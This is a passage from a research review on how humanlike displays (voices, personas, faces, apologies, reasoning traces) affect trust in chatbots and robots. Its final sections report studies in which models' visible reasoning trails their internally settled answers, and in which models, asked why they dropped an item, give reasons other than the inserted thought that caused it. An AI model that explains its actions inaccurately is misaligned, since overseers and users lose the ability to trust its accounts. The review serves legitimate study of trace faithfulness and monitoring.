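*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the same two manipulations to compare 1,530 Americans from four generations. The voice raised perceived accuracy to a similar degree in every generation, and "I" again had no general effect. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, trusted the system less and found it less humanlike whichever version they used. The voice's similar effect across generations is some evidence against Heyselaar's suggestion, made after the failed replication with desktop computers, that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. If that were so, the voice should probably have had less effect on the youngest adults.

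### Social presence without more trust

Other studies found that humanlike cues did not increase trust. *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages* (Heppner, 2024) describes an experiment with 168 people in which social cues in short messages made chatbots seem warmer and more humanlike but had no effect on perceived competence or trust. *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025) also reported that humanlike design cues did not foster trust.

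Two German experiments suggest a reason. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, had 868 people talk to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces, which link the brain to a machine. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a chip icon and wrote concise, factual replies. The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and did not test reliance. They also did not hold the answers constant, since the two versions wrote in different styles.

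People felt a stronger sense of a relationship with the Kai version of the chatbot than with the other version, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Trust did not differ significantly between the two versions, nor did perceived credibility or usefulness.

Further analysis suggested that Kai had two opposite effects on trust, which canceled out. People who talked to Kai reported more social presence, the feeling of interacting with someone responsive, and people who felt more social presence trusted the chatbot more. Together, these links imply a gain in trust of about 0.26 points. Since Kai didn't increase trust overall, something else about it must have lowered trust by at least as much. Silva Luna and colleagues suggest that people can feel connected to a chatbot and still be cautious about calling it useful or safe.

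However, the link between social presence and trust is only a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned people to Kai or InfoBot, but they couldn't randomly assign how much social presence participants felt. Someone who enjoyed the conversation for another reason might have rated both social presence and trust highly.

The answers may also have been noisy. The researchers originally planned to exclude anyone who gave the same response throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about 76% of participants. They relaxed the rule before analyzing the data.

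In the other experiment, 862 people read a news article about a chatbot rather than using one. The chatbot had answered patients' questions better than doctors. When the article emphasized the risks of AI, describing the chatbot as precise and objective raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. Describing it as warm and empathetic raised trust by 0.28 points, but this gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the article emphasized progress, neither description raised trust.

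Machinelike language seems to have reassured readers when the article gave them reason to worry. A designer who wants people to trust a medical chatbot might do better to make it sound mechanical than friendly. But these readers were judging a description, and the same kind of language gave InfoBot no significant advantage when people could talk to it.

### Affective and cognitive trust

A single trust score can hide opposing effects, so Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, measured cognitive trust (in the system's competence) separately from affective trust (in its goodwill). They had 1,256 people, most of them American, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had a photograph of a man or a picture of a computer, a name (David) or a code number, and a human or a machine writing style. The human style included small talk. The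 style also covered details such as the "thinking" dots shown during a wait, so it mixed signs of feeling with signs of deliberation.

The human style made the adviser seem slightly more humanlike (4.00 against 3.71 out of 7). The photograph had a borderline effect, and the name made no difference. None of the three significantly changed either kind of trust.

However, people who perceived the adviser as more humanlike trusted it more. Perceived humanlikeness correlated 0.59 with affective trust and 0.39 with cognitive trust. But the adviser's design explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived humanlikeness. Most of the variation was among people who saw the same design, so the correlations mainly show that people who tend to see an adviser as humanlike also tend to trust it.

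Even if the correlation of 0.59 between perceived humanlikeness and affective trust were entirely causal, changing the writing style would have had only a small effect on affective trust. The change raised perceived humanlikeness by 0.29 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Affective trust would then have risen by about 0.1 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.59), or 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

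People with more cognitive trust thought the recommended investment was less risky, but people with more affective trust did not, and if anything thought it was slightly riskier. Only cognitive trust therefore fits the claim in the paper's abstract that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust. Among people who said they knew a lot about finance, those who found the adviser more humanlike saw more risk in its recommendation.

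This supports the idea that a user can feel comfortable with a chatbot without thinking its advice is safer. However, Reani and colleagues measured perceived risk rather than reliance. They asked how risky it would be to follow the recommendation, but did not record whether anyone would have invested. Everyone followed the same guided steps, but the human and machine styles used different words. The study also did not test whether the recommendation was good.

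### A stated reliability figure

A chatbot's manner might matter less if users knew how often it was right. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt varied both manner and reliability information in a study of 606 Dutch speakers. Participants watched a video, just under two minutes long, of a first responder asking a chatbot about a burning building. The chatbot's language was either humanlike or machinelike. One group received no information about its reliability, a second read that it was about 75% correct, and a third read the same figure and saw dark and light blue highlighting that marked the more and less certain statements.

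Neither the language nor the reliability information significantly changed trust, and the two did not interact. Average trust was between 4.71 and 4.97 out of 7 in all six groups, and was highest in the two groups with no reliability figure. It is unclear whether the reliability figure lowered trust slightly, because the paper reports a p-value of 0.072, but its F value of 3.14 implies a p-value of about 0.04.

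The experiment can't show whether a reliability figure outweighs the effect of a chatbot's humanlike manner on trust, because the manner had no such effect. The 75% figure was also a poor choice, because people who hadn't seen it already guessed, on average, that the chatbot was right 68% to 69% of the time. Only about half of those who read the figure without the highlighting later remembered receiving any information about reliability. Showing a figure of 40% beside each answer would have been a better test.

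People remembered slightly fewer facts about the fire when the chatbot used humanlike language, perhaps because that version was wordier. Among those who used the humanlike version, people who had received reliability information also remembered less than those who had not (about 5.0 and 4.8 out of 7 in the two informed groups, against 5.6 in the uninformed group). Kellij and Kerstholt had not predicted this and recommend testing it again.

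Participants also said how likely they would be to send a team into the building, wait for help, or do nothing. Their answers did not differ significantly between versions. The answers measure reliance only indirectly, because participants watched someone else's conversation and then said what they would do.

### Personas and source checking

A persona might also affect whether people check an answer. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) showed 57 people a simulated conversation with a search assistant about coffee and heart health. A friendly version used emojis and jokes and described filtered coffee as healthier and "tastier too!". A scientific version used statistics and called it "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog arteries.

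Both personas gave the same facts, and each made one factual error in three answers. Each answer had two links to accurate sources. The researchers then asked three true-or-false questions to measure how often participants agreed with the assistant and how often they were right.

The researchers expected the scientific persona to sound more certain and discourage people from checking its answers. People with the friendly persona opened the source pages more often, but they did not click on significantly more distinct links. Persona made no significant difference to agreement with the assistant, trust, or accuracy on the questions, so any extra checking had no detectable benefit.

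The difference in page views is also weak evidence. Two thirds of the participants clicked on no links, and four opened source pages more than 20 times each, so a few people had a large influence on the result. The researchers used Poisson regression, which assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean. Here, the mean was 3.6 page views and the variance about 58, so the model makes the results look more certain than they are. It also estimated 18 coefficients from 57 people. The coefficient for persona was −71, which, taken literally, means a reduction in page views by a factor of more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

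The pattern also depended on health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. People with high health literacy checked more with the friendly persona, while those with low health literacy checked more with the scientific one. Degachi and colleagues suggest that the second group may have found the scientific answers hard to understand and looked for help in the sources. The low-literacy group had only 17 people across both personas, so the reversal may not be real.

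The source links may have raised trust without anyone using them. One participant was satisfied because the assistant had supplied links, but added, "I did not double check it." The links in this study were accurate, and checking them would have exposed the error. But people who trust an answer because it has links may trust it just as much when the linked page contradicts it.

Degachi and colleagues propose changing the persona during a conversation according to the system's confidence, so that users check more when an answer is doubtful. Unlike a fixed persona, this could help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only if they respond as intended. If the effect does reverse with health literacy, the same change of tone would encourage some people to check and discourage others.

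### Why the results differ

The table lists the main experiments. None retrained a model to be warmer, which could change its answers as well as its manner.

| Experiment | What varied | Participants | Effect on trust | Same answers in every version? | Reliance measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, second experiment | Name, emojis and timing; warmth | 2,400 in six countries | None overall; higher in Brazil, lower with one version in Japan | No | No |
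| Cohn and colleagues (2024) | Voice; "I" or "the system" | 2,165 in the US | Voice raised perceived accuracy but not overall trustworthiness; "I" had mixed effects | Yes | No |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, article | Warm or machinelike description | 862 in Germany | Machinelike description raised trust when the article stressed risk | No answers shown | No |
| Silva Luna and colleagues, chatbot | Warm Kai or factual InfoBot | 868 in Germany | None overall | No | No |
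| Reani and colleagues | Photo, name and writing style | 1,256, mostly in the US | None significant, cognitive or affective | Same steps, different wording | No |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | Humanlike language; reliability information | 606 Dutch speakers | None significant | Same situation, different wording | Stated intentions only |
| Degachi and colleagues | Friendly or scientific persona | 57 in the EU and UK | None significant | Same facts, different wording | Yes |

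The clearest positive result was for voice, and it came from asking participants whether individual answers were accurate. Judging an answer's accuracy is different from judging a system's trustworthiness, and people may change their minds about one more easily than the other. A small effect would also have been easier to detect in the accuracy ratings, because each participant rated the accuracy of 20 answers but rated the system's overall trustworthiness only once.

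Many of the other manipulations were weak. GPT-4o is friendly and fluent by default, so even the least humanlike version in the six-country experiment was probably more humanlike than most older chatbots. In the video of the fire, humanlike language raised ratings of humanlikeness by only 0.23 points out of five. A voice is a more obvious change than a friendlier sentence, which may be another reason it had an effect.

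Humanlike design can also have opposite effects that cancel out when averaged. A warm style may make a financial adviser seem kinder but less professional, and the same emojis may please some users and irritate others. Some users could therefore overtrust a chatbot and others distrust it even when the average effect is zero.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing correlations with experimental effects. In several of these studies, people who saw the chatbot as humanlike or lively trusted it more, but making it more humanlike did not raise trust. The experiments therefore give little support for expecting a new avatar to make people trust a company's chatbot more, even if the company finds this correlation when it surveys its users.

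Only the smallest study tested whether a persona leads people to accept wrong answers. A larger experiment could give participants both right and wrong answers about drug interactions, varying the chatbot's warmth and voice without changing the facts. It could pay participants for each correct decision and report separately how often they accepted right and wrong answers.

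## Laboratory studies with robots

Designers can make a robot look thoughtful or sorry by programming its head, face and arms as well as its words. A robot's mistakes are also easier to see than a chatbot's. A person cooking with a robot knows at once if it drops an egg, but may never learn that a chatbot's answer about ibuprofen was wrong. Researchers can therefore use robots to study how a display affects trust after the user has noticed an error.

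### Robots that appear to think

People often look away while they work out an answer. Andrist, Tan and colleagues (2014), in *Conversational Gaze Aversion for Humanlike Robots*, programmed this habit into NAO, a small humanoid robot that has to turn its head because it can't move its eyes. Their software combined these head turns with face tracking and with idle motions that made the robot seem alive. In an experiment with 30 people, participants saw the head turns as intentional and found the robot more thoughtful. Looking away also helped the robot manage whose turn it was to speak, a benefit that doesn't depend on increasing trust.

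Asia Research News' *That ‘uhh... lemme think’ face you make?* describes more recent work, co-led by Hiroshima University and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, on an android called Nikola. The researchers filmed 40 young adults answering questions and identified five facial patterns associated with thinking. They programmed Nikola to show one of these, narrowed eyes under a furrowed brow, and had 89 online workers rate videos of it. The workers rated this face as more thoughtful, genuine, humanlike and appropriate, and less eerie, than a neutral face or a furrowed smile.

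Next, 40 Japanese students watched videos in which either Nikola or a chatbot received a question, paused for 2.5 seconds and replied "Of course!" During the pause, Nikola either furrowed its brow or kept a neutral face, and the chatbot displayed either dots or a blank speech bubble. The furrowed brow and the dots both gave an impression of thinking. Students rated the dots higher as a sign that the system was processing information, probably because they already knew what the dots meant. The furrowed brow made Nikola seem more humanlike.

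None of these ratings measures trust. The reply was always "Of course!", so the students also had no substantial answer to believe or doubt.

*Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism* describes an experiment that measured trust in Pepper, a humanoid robot. For some participants, Pepper spoke its "thoughts" aloud to explain what it was doing, much as a reasoning panel does on a screen. Those participants found Pepper animated and intelligent. Trust rose after people met Pepper, whether or not it spoke its thoughts. The researchers suggest that the novelty of a first meeting may have hidden a small difference, and they point out that the task involved no risk. Similarly, in text chat, longer pauses made GPT-4o's answers seem more thoughtful without detectably changing trust.

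### The robot that dropped an egg

Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016), in *Believing in BERT*, tested how people react when a robot makes a mistake and apologizes. Their robot, BERT2, has a humanoid upper body and a partly digital face. It handed people polystyrene eggs and a container of salt for a pretend omelet. The researchers recruited 23 people aged 22 to 72 and analyzed data from 21, because the robot malfunctioned too badly for the other two to finish.

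Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order, and then chose one for a job as a kitchen assistant. Version A was silent and never dropped an egg. Version B was also silent, but it dropped an egg and then tried a different way of handing eggs over. Version C made the same mistake and correction, but it could talk. It asked whether participants were ready for each item. After dropping the egg, it looked sad, said "I'm sorry" and warned them that it would try something different.

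| | A: silent, no error | B: silent, dropped an egg | C: expressive, dropped an egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.00 | 2.66 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.76 |
| Participants who chose it | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Participants trusted C significantly more than B, although both had dropped an egg, and about as much as A, which had not. C's expressive display apparently made up for the entire loss of trust from the error. C had also changed its method after the error, which justified some recovery of trust, but B made the same change and still received the lowest trust ratings.

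The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the apology, because the speech, the sad face and the apology all changed together. People who chose C mostly mentioned its ability to communicate. One explained that its voice "stopped me wondering what was happening next", which is useful for knowing when to hold out a hand. Almost everyone was surprised when B changed its method without warning. A robot that gave the same prompts in a flat voice, with no apology or sad face, might have done just as well.

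The preference for C is also less certain than it may seem from the 15 votes. If all 21 participants had chosen between A and C by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 8% of the time. No version scored above the midpoint of the trust scale, so participants preferred C without trusting it much.

C took about two minutes (50%) longer than the other versions and had trouble recognizing speech in at least nine sessions. Even so, participants felt less rushed with C than with A, and three said A seemed slow.

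At the end, C asked participants whether it had done well and whether it had got the job. It could recognize only "yes" or "no", and at least nine people struggled to answer. One participant wrote "emotional blackmail" in his notes. Another man thought "no" was the appropriate answer but "felt really bad saying it". He remembered the robot's face as sad, although the researchers had not programmed any expression for that moment.

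Hamacher and colleagues conclude that people may lie to a robot to avoid hurting its feelings, but they describe only one clear case. A woman answered "maybe", which the robot didn't recognize. She then said "yes", but later chose A for the job. She may have wanted to spare the robot's feelings, or just to end an awkward exchange.

If people do lie to expressive robots, the display could do harm even when it doesn't affect trust. Hamacher and colleagues give the example of a robot that checks whether an elderly person has taken their medicine. A patient who didn't want to disappoint it might say yes and leave the pills in the box.

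### Apologies, promises and compensation

When asked, most people say they want robots to admit mistakes. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 77% of participants reported that their trust fell when a robot didn't acknowledge an error, and 87% said an apology was effective in restoring it. These figures are self-reports, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of people's reactions to robots that apologize and robots that don't.

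Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) report that such comparisons have produced mixed results. They compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence after moral and performance-related failures, and titled their paper *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*. Compensation usually takes more resources to provide than an apology, so it is closer to the "expensive" cues that Liao and Sundar favor.

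*Robot Broken Promise?* describes an online study of a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its nonverbal signals. Participants trusted the robot significantly less when it made a promise and broke it by failing again than when it gave a general apology. This reaction is sensible because a broken promise is evidence that the robot's statements about itself are unreliable.

### Expressive gestures and social errors

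In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that stayed expressive while making mistakes but did not apologize for them. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot, Pepper, which a hidden operator controlled from a script. Half met an expressive version that made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while the others heard the same lines from a version that stayed still.

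Each session had three rounds, and each round began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. Participants then chose which of three items would be most useful for surviving on a desert island, and the robot, Pepper, argued for a different one. Each round ended with participants ranking five paintings and hearing Pepper's critique, after which they could revise their ranking. Pepper reasoned soundly in the first two rounds, but in the third it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked participants to repeat themselves and defended its choices with illogical arguments.

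The researchers measured trust with a questionnaire. They measured reliance, which they call influence, by how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also recorded activity at the front of the brain with a wearable sensor and tested saliva for oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding.

Trust in both versions of Pepper fell sharply when the robot made errors, and its influence fell by more than half. Accounts of the study differ on whether expressiveness made the loss of trust worse. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with the expressive Pepper. According to the paper's abstract, expressive design "can make robot errors disproportionately damaging to trust".

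However, in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when it messes up*, four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) write that errors reduced trust and influence "whether or not the robot was expressive". They explain that expressiveness instead changed how participants' brains handled the errors. Topoglu's dissertation, *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (2026), which includes this experiment, summarizes the effect of animation in the same way. The study is therefore better evidence that expressiveness changes how people process a robot's errors than that it makes them lose more trust.

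The researchers propose that people see a mistake by a motionless robot as a malfunction, but the same mistake by an expressive robot as a social violation, like rudeness from a person. When the expressive Pepper made errors, activity rose in a brain region that helps detect broken norms and in another that helps people infer others' intentions. The two regions also became more closely coordinated. Closer coordination predicted higher oxytocin, which predicted lower trust, which in turn predicted less influence. The researchers found this chain only with the expressive robot, and suggest that the oxytocin reflected vigilance rather than bonding.

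The chain comes from an exploratory analysis of correlations among about 25 men, so it can't establish that one step caused the next. The errors also came in the last round of a long session, when some participants may have been tired or bored. Further analyses that varied the order supported the pattern only weakly.

All the participants were young men, and they all met the same model of robot. The errors were mainly conversational, and some, such as interrupting, were rude. Gestures might have no effect on how people react to errors that aren't rude, such as dropping an egg or getting a fact about a drug wrong.

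This could help explain why an expressive manner helped BERT but apparently didn't protect Pepper. BERT also acknowledged its error with a sad face and an apology, while Pepper kept nodding and gesturing as before. Ayaz and colleagues want to test whether an apology would repair trust in Pepper. Warm language may also help. Xu, Chen and You (2023), in *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to a Credible and Socially Present Robot*, cite an experiment in which Pepper's perceived warmth offset the harm done by its errors.

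Participants were right to follow Pepper's advice less often once its arguments stopped making sense, so their loss of trust was not necessarily a bad outcome. Gestures improve the calibration of trust if they make people more alert to bad reasoning, but worsen it if they make people reject good advice because the robot interrupted them. This experiment can't distinguish the two effects because the interruptions and the bad arguments came in the same round.

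### Names, faces and voices

Waytz and colleagues (2014) gave a self-driving car a name, a gender and a human voice, and people reported trusting it more than the same car without these features, according to Carter, Loft and Visser's *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023). *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites this result and a robot study by Natarajan and Gombolay, in which anthropomorphism was one of the strongest predictors of trust and compliance.

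Waytz and colleagues added the name, gender and voice together, so their result doesn't show which one mattered. The voice seems the most likely cause, because in the chatbot experiments a voice made answers seem more accurate, while a financial adviser's name made no difference.

Humanlike features may also slow the loss of trust. In experiments published in 2016, Ewart de Visser and his colleagues gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust declined more slowly when the adviser was more humanlike, so people went on trusting bad advice for longer.

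This result may be consistent with the Pepper study, because a gradual decline is easier to overlook than Pepper's rudeness. A humanlike manner could make people slower to notice occasional wrong answers and still make them react strongly to an obvious social offense.

Carter and colleagues tested whether a humanlike display could help people recognize errors. They had 98 students identify the type and heading of ships in a periscope simulator, with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and never right in fog, which made it right half the time overall. Some participants saw a picture of a humanoid robot on the screen, and others saw a camera lens.

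SAM's voice also varied among three groups. The first heard a monotone, and the second heard rising and falling inflections assigned at random. For the third, the voice fell when SAM's advice was right and rose, as if asking a question, on the part that was wrong. Participants found both inflected voices more humanlike than the monotone, but only the inflections that signaled errors improved trust, calibration and confidence in the advice people accepted. The humanoid picture had no detectable effect on any of these.

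These conditions were ideal because SAM's voice marked every error and even showed which half of the answer was wrong. Real systems can't detect their own mistakes so reliably. If a voice sounded uncertain on only some wrong answers, people might trust the other wrong answers more because it sounded sure of them.

A system can also signal uncertainty visually. Carter and colleagues cite a study of a semi-automated car in which a shrugging cartoon character indicated uncertainty. Drivers who saw it reported more trust, calibrated their behavior better and responded more quickly.

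### Following a faulty robot in an emergency

People can also overtrust a robot that shows no emotion. Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a fire for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a brightly colored robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each participant to a conference room before the fire. With some participants, it went into the wrong room and circled around before finding the right one. A hidden researcher controlled the robot throughout.

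Once the participant was inside with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The participant opened the door and saw the robot, now lit with red LEDs, pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway the participant had originally come through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform poorly.

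The researchers also ran smaller exploratory studies, which brought the total to 42 volunteers. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

The closest thing the robot had to a humanlike display was a pair of white "arms" that served as pointers. The label on its side was a different kind of trustworthiness cue. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants "seem willing to believe in the stated purpose of the robot" even after seeing it make mistakes. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure may have treated the robot as an authority figure.

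Danger may have contributed, since people in the researchers' earlier virtual simulations did not follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real fear may increase overtrust, or that people in danger may want to share responsibility for the decision. A less worrying possibility is that participants followed the robot without trusting it much. They may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them at risk, or chosen the back exit because smoke filled the hallway.

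The group that had seen the robot fail was also small, with 13 people. Even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow such a robot, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all 13 people in a group that size would follow it.

The experiment shows that people will follow a robot that has no friendly face. It can't show whether such a face would increase compliance, because everyone in the main experiment already followed the robot. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) says that the effect of humanlike features on people in an evacuation is still speculative, and describes a virtual-reality system for testing such questions.

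### Average effects across studies

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, generally find that humanlike features raise trust, but they disagree about how much. *Talking body* summarizes the results of the best-known meta-analysis for robots, by Roesler and colleagues (2021). Carter and colleagues describe an older meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues on humanlike faces. Xu and colleagues combined studies of social cues in robots. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025) included other AI agents as well as robots.

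| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Result for trust |
|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | 25 studies of humanlike faces, published 1996–2005 | Small positive effect |
| Roesler and colleagues | 78 studies of robots, about 6,000 people, many outcomes | Medium positive effect |
| Xu and colleagues | 44 effect sizes for trust in social robots, 4,147 people | Small overall, medium to large for faces and movement |
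| Zhou and colleagues | 62 studies of robots and other agents, 18,878 people | Moderate positive correlation, weaker for physical robots |

A medium effect is conventionally half a standard deviation, which means that the average person who met the humanlike robot would be more trusting than about 69% of those who met the plain one. Yee and colleagues estimated a smaller effect, with a humanlike face explaining about 2% of the variation in trust. That corresponds to roughly 0.3 standard deviations if the groups being compared are the same size.

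The weaker result for physical robots is surprising if a body makes a machine seem more like a person. Zhou and colleagues also found weaker effects when people met the agent in person than when they interacted remotely. This may be because people in the same room can watch what a robot does, while people who see only a picture or video must judge it mostly by its appearance and manner. In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, for example, people watched videos of a robot advising a player in a shell game. They expected to trust the robot more when it behaved warmly, but they never had to depend on its advice.

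Effects also vary widely between studies, which averages don't show. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes several experiments in which humanlike features affected trust only under certain conditions or not at all. The effects may fade with experience. Carter and colleagues cite research in which novices placed more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they understood what the robots could do. Many laboratory studies last a single session and would miss such a change.

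Most of the evidence concerns attitudes, and Carter and colleagues conclude from their review that humanlike features affect the trust people report more often than their behavior. The averages also can't show whether trust became better calibrated, because few experiments have varied both a robot's reliability and its manner.

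## Tests of whether displays track what models do

A display misleads people who rely on it only if it is a poor guide to reliability. Researchers can test this without human participants. They can ask a model questions with known answers and compare the displays that accompany right and wrong answers. They can examine the model's internals to check whether its reasoning trace matches what it is computing. They can also retrain a model to adopt a different manner and compare how many mistakes it makes before and after. These tests show whether a display reflects a real property of the system, as a warranted cue must, but not how users will interpret it.

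### Reading an answer before it appears

A reasoning panel that compares options suggests that the model hasn't settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this impression is correct for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps to solve.

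The researchers estimated the model's answer at many points in each trace, using three methods:

- **Probes:** A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. The researchers trained probes on partial traces, labeled with the answer the model eventually gave, and tested them on new questions. Probes that read the activations at a single word did little better than chance. The successful ones combined activations from the whole trace so far, giving some more weight than others.
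- **Forced answers:** The researchers interrupted the trace and made the model choose a letter at once.
- **A text monitor:** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and reported which answer it had settled on, or "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

The monitor gets only the text that a user reading the full trace would see. If the probe can identify the final answer long before the monitor can, the trace still looks like deliberation after the answer is largely settled. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, a term that doesn't imply intent to deceive.

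On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved during the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's traces seem to have been partly performative even on hard questions.

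The answer probably appears early on easy questions because recalling a fact takes so little computation that the model can do it while processing the question, before writing anything. A problem with several steps may need intermediate text. Results from smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 support this explanation. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could read the largest model's answer early in the trace, but its accuracy for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

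One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" had meant. Before the trace began, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with more than 90% confidence. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

Performative text can still be useful if it includes checks that occasionally catch a mistake. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the model used 68% fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. A model that had been right on 90 questions in 100 would be right on about 87. If waiting time is proportional to the number of tokens, a nine-second wait would shrink to about three seconds.

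The size of the gap also depends on the monitor. The researchers let it answer "N/A" so that it wouldn't solve the question itself, and a monitor that gave that answer more often would make the same trace look more performative.

A user who takes a long trace as a sign of hard work will overestimate the model's effort most on easy questions. The model is also most likely to be right on those questions, so this mistake needn't produce much overtrust.

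### Backtracking and shifts in belief

In its traces, a model often appears to change its mind, as when it backtracks, reconsiders or announces a sudden realization. If these moments were purely performative, they should be equally common whether or not the internal signal was uncertain. Boppana and colleagues compared 215 of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with 307 in which it did. The moments occurred about 2.0 times per 100 steps in the traces with consistently high confidence and 4.5 times in the others.

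This is good evidence that backtracking partly reflects real uncertainty, but it doesn't support the abstract's statement that backtracking occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. If traces in both groups were equally long, about 24% of the apparent changes of mind would come from traces in which the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The true share may be lower, since these traces are probably shorter.

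A "wait" on screen also does not reliably mark the moment when the model's answer changes. With DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as elsewhere in the trace. This pattern did not appear on GPQA, and with gpt-oss-120b the text seemed to change before the probe's reading did. The results also depended heavily on how large a shift the researchers counted and how many steps they examined.

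In some traces, the text and the probe's reading change together. DeepSeek-R1 initially favored an answer to a programming question that would have been correct in Python 2. At step 38, the trace included a statement that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's reading moved to a different answer.

### Text written after the answer has settled

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace. Qwen3-4B, a small model, changed its answer in only 32% of cases, averaged over four kinds of task. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after it last changed its answer.

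The average combines very different results across tasks. When the researchers counted every change, however brief, Qwen3-4B's answer changed at least once during the trace on 81% of mathematical problems with a numeric answer, 41% of multiple-choice questions, and 2% of tasks that required choosing a software tool. The title therefore describes tool selection much better than mathematics.

Even on harder tests, including GPQA and the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the models wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after their answer last changed. But the last change is identifiable only in hindsight. This measure would count a student's check of a correct sum as redundant, even though the check wasn't wasted. Stopping the model early is a better test of redundancy. On Qwen3-4B, using a probe to choose when to stop saved about 500 tokens per question and reduced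 accuracy by less than 2%. Datta and colleagues didn't test the largest models or very long traces, where answers might settle differently.

### Inserted thoughts

Text in a trace can also change the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for 50 lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included one particular item in each list, such as Albert Einstein among the scientists. The researchers inserted a sentence into the trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans.

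The models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without an inserted thought, but usually dropped it with one. The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing and counted how often the reply gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

| Model | Still included the item, extreme reason | Still included the item, plausible reason | Acknowledged the extreme reason | Acknowledged the plausible reason |
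|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Most replies gave some other reason, such as a wish to cover diverse fields. Someone who only asked for an explanation would usually not have learned about the sentence that removed Einstein, which was visible in the full trace. A raw trace can therefore be better evidence of how a model reached its answer than a justification written afterwards, even though users in earlier experiments found such justifications more helpful.

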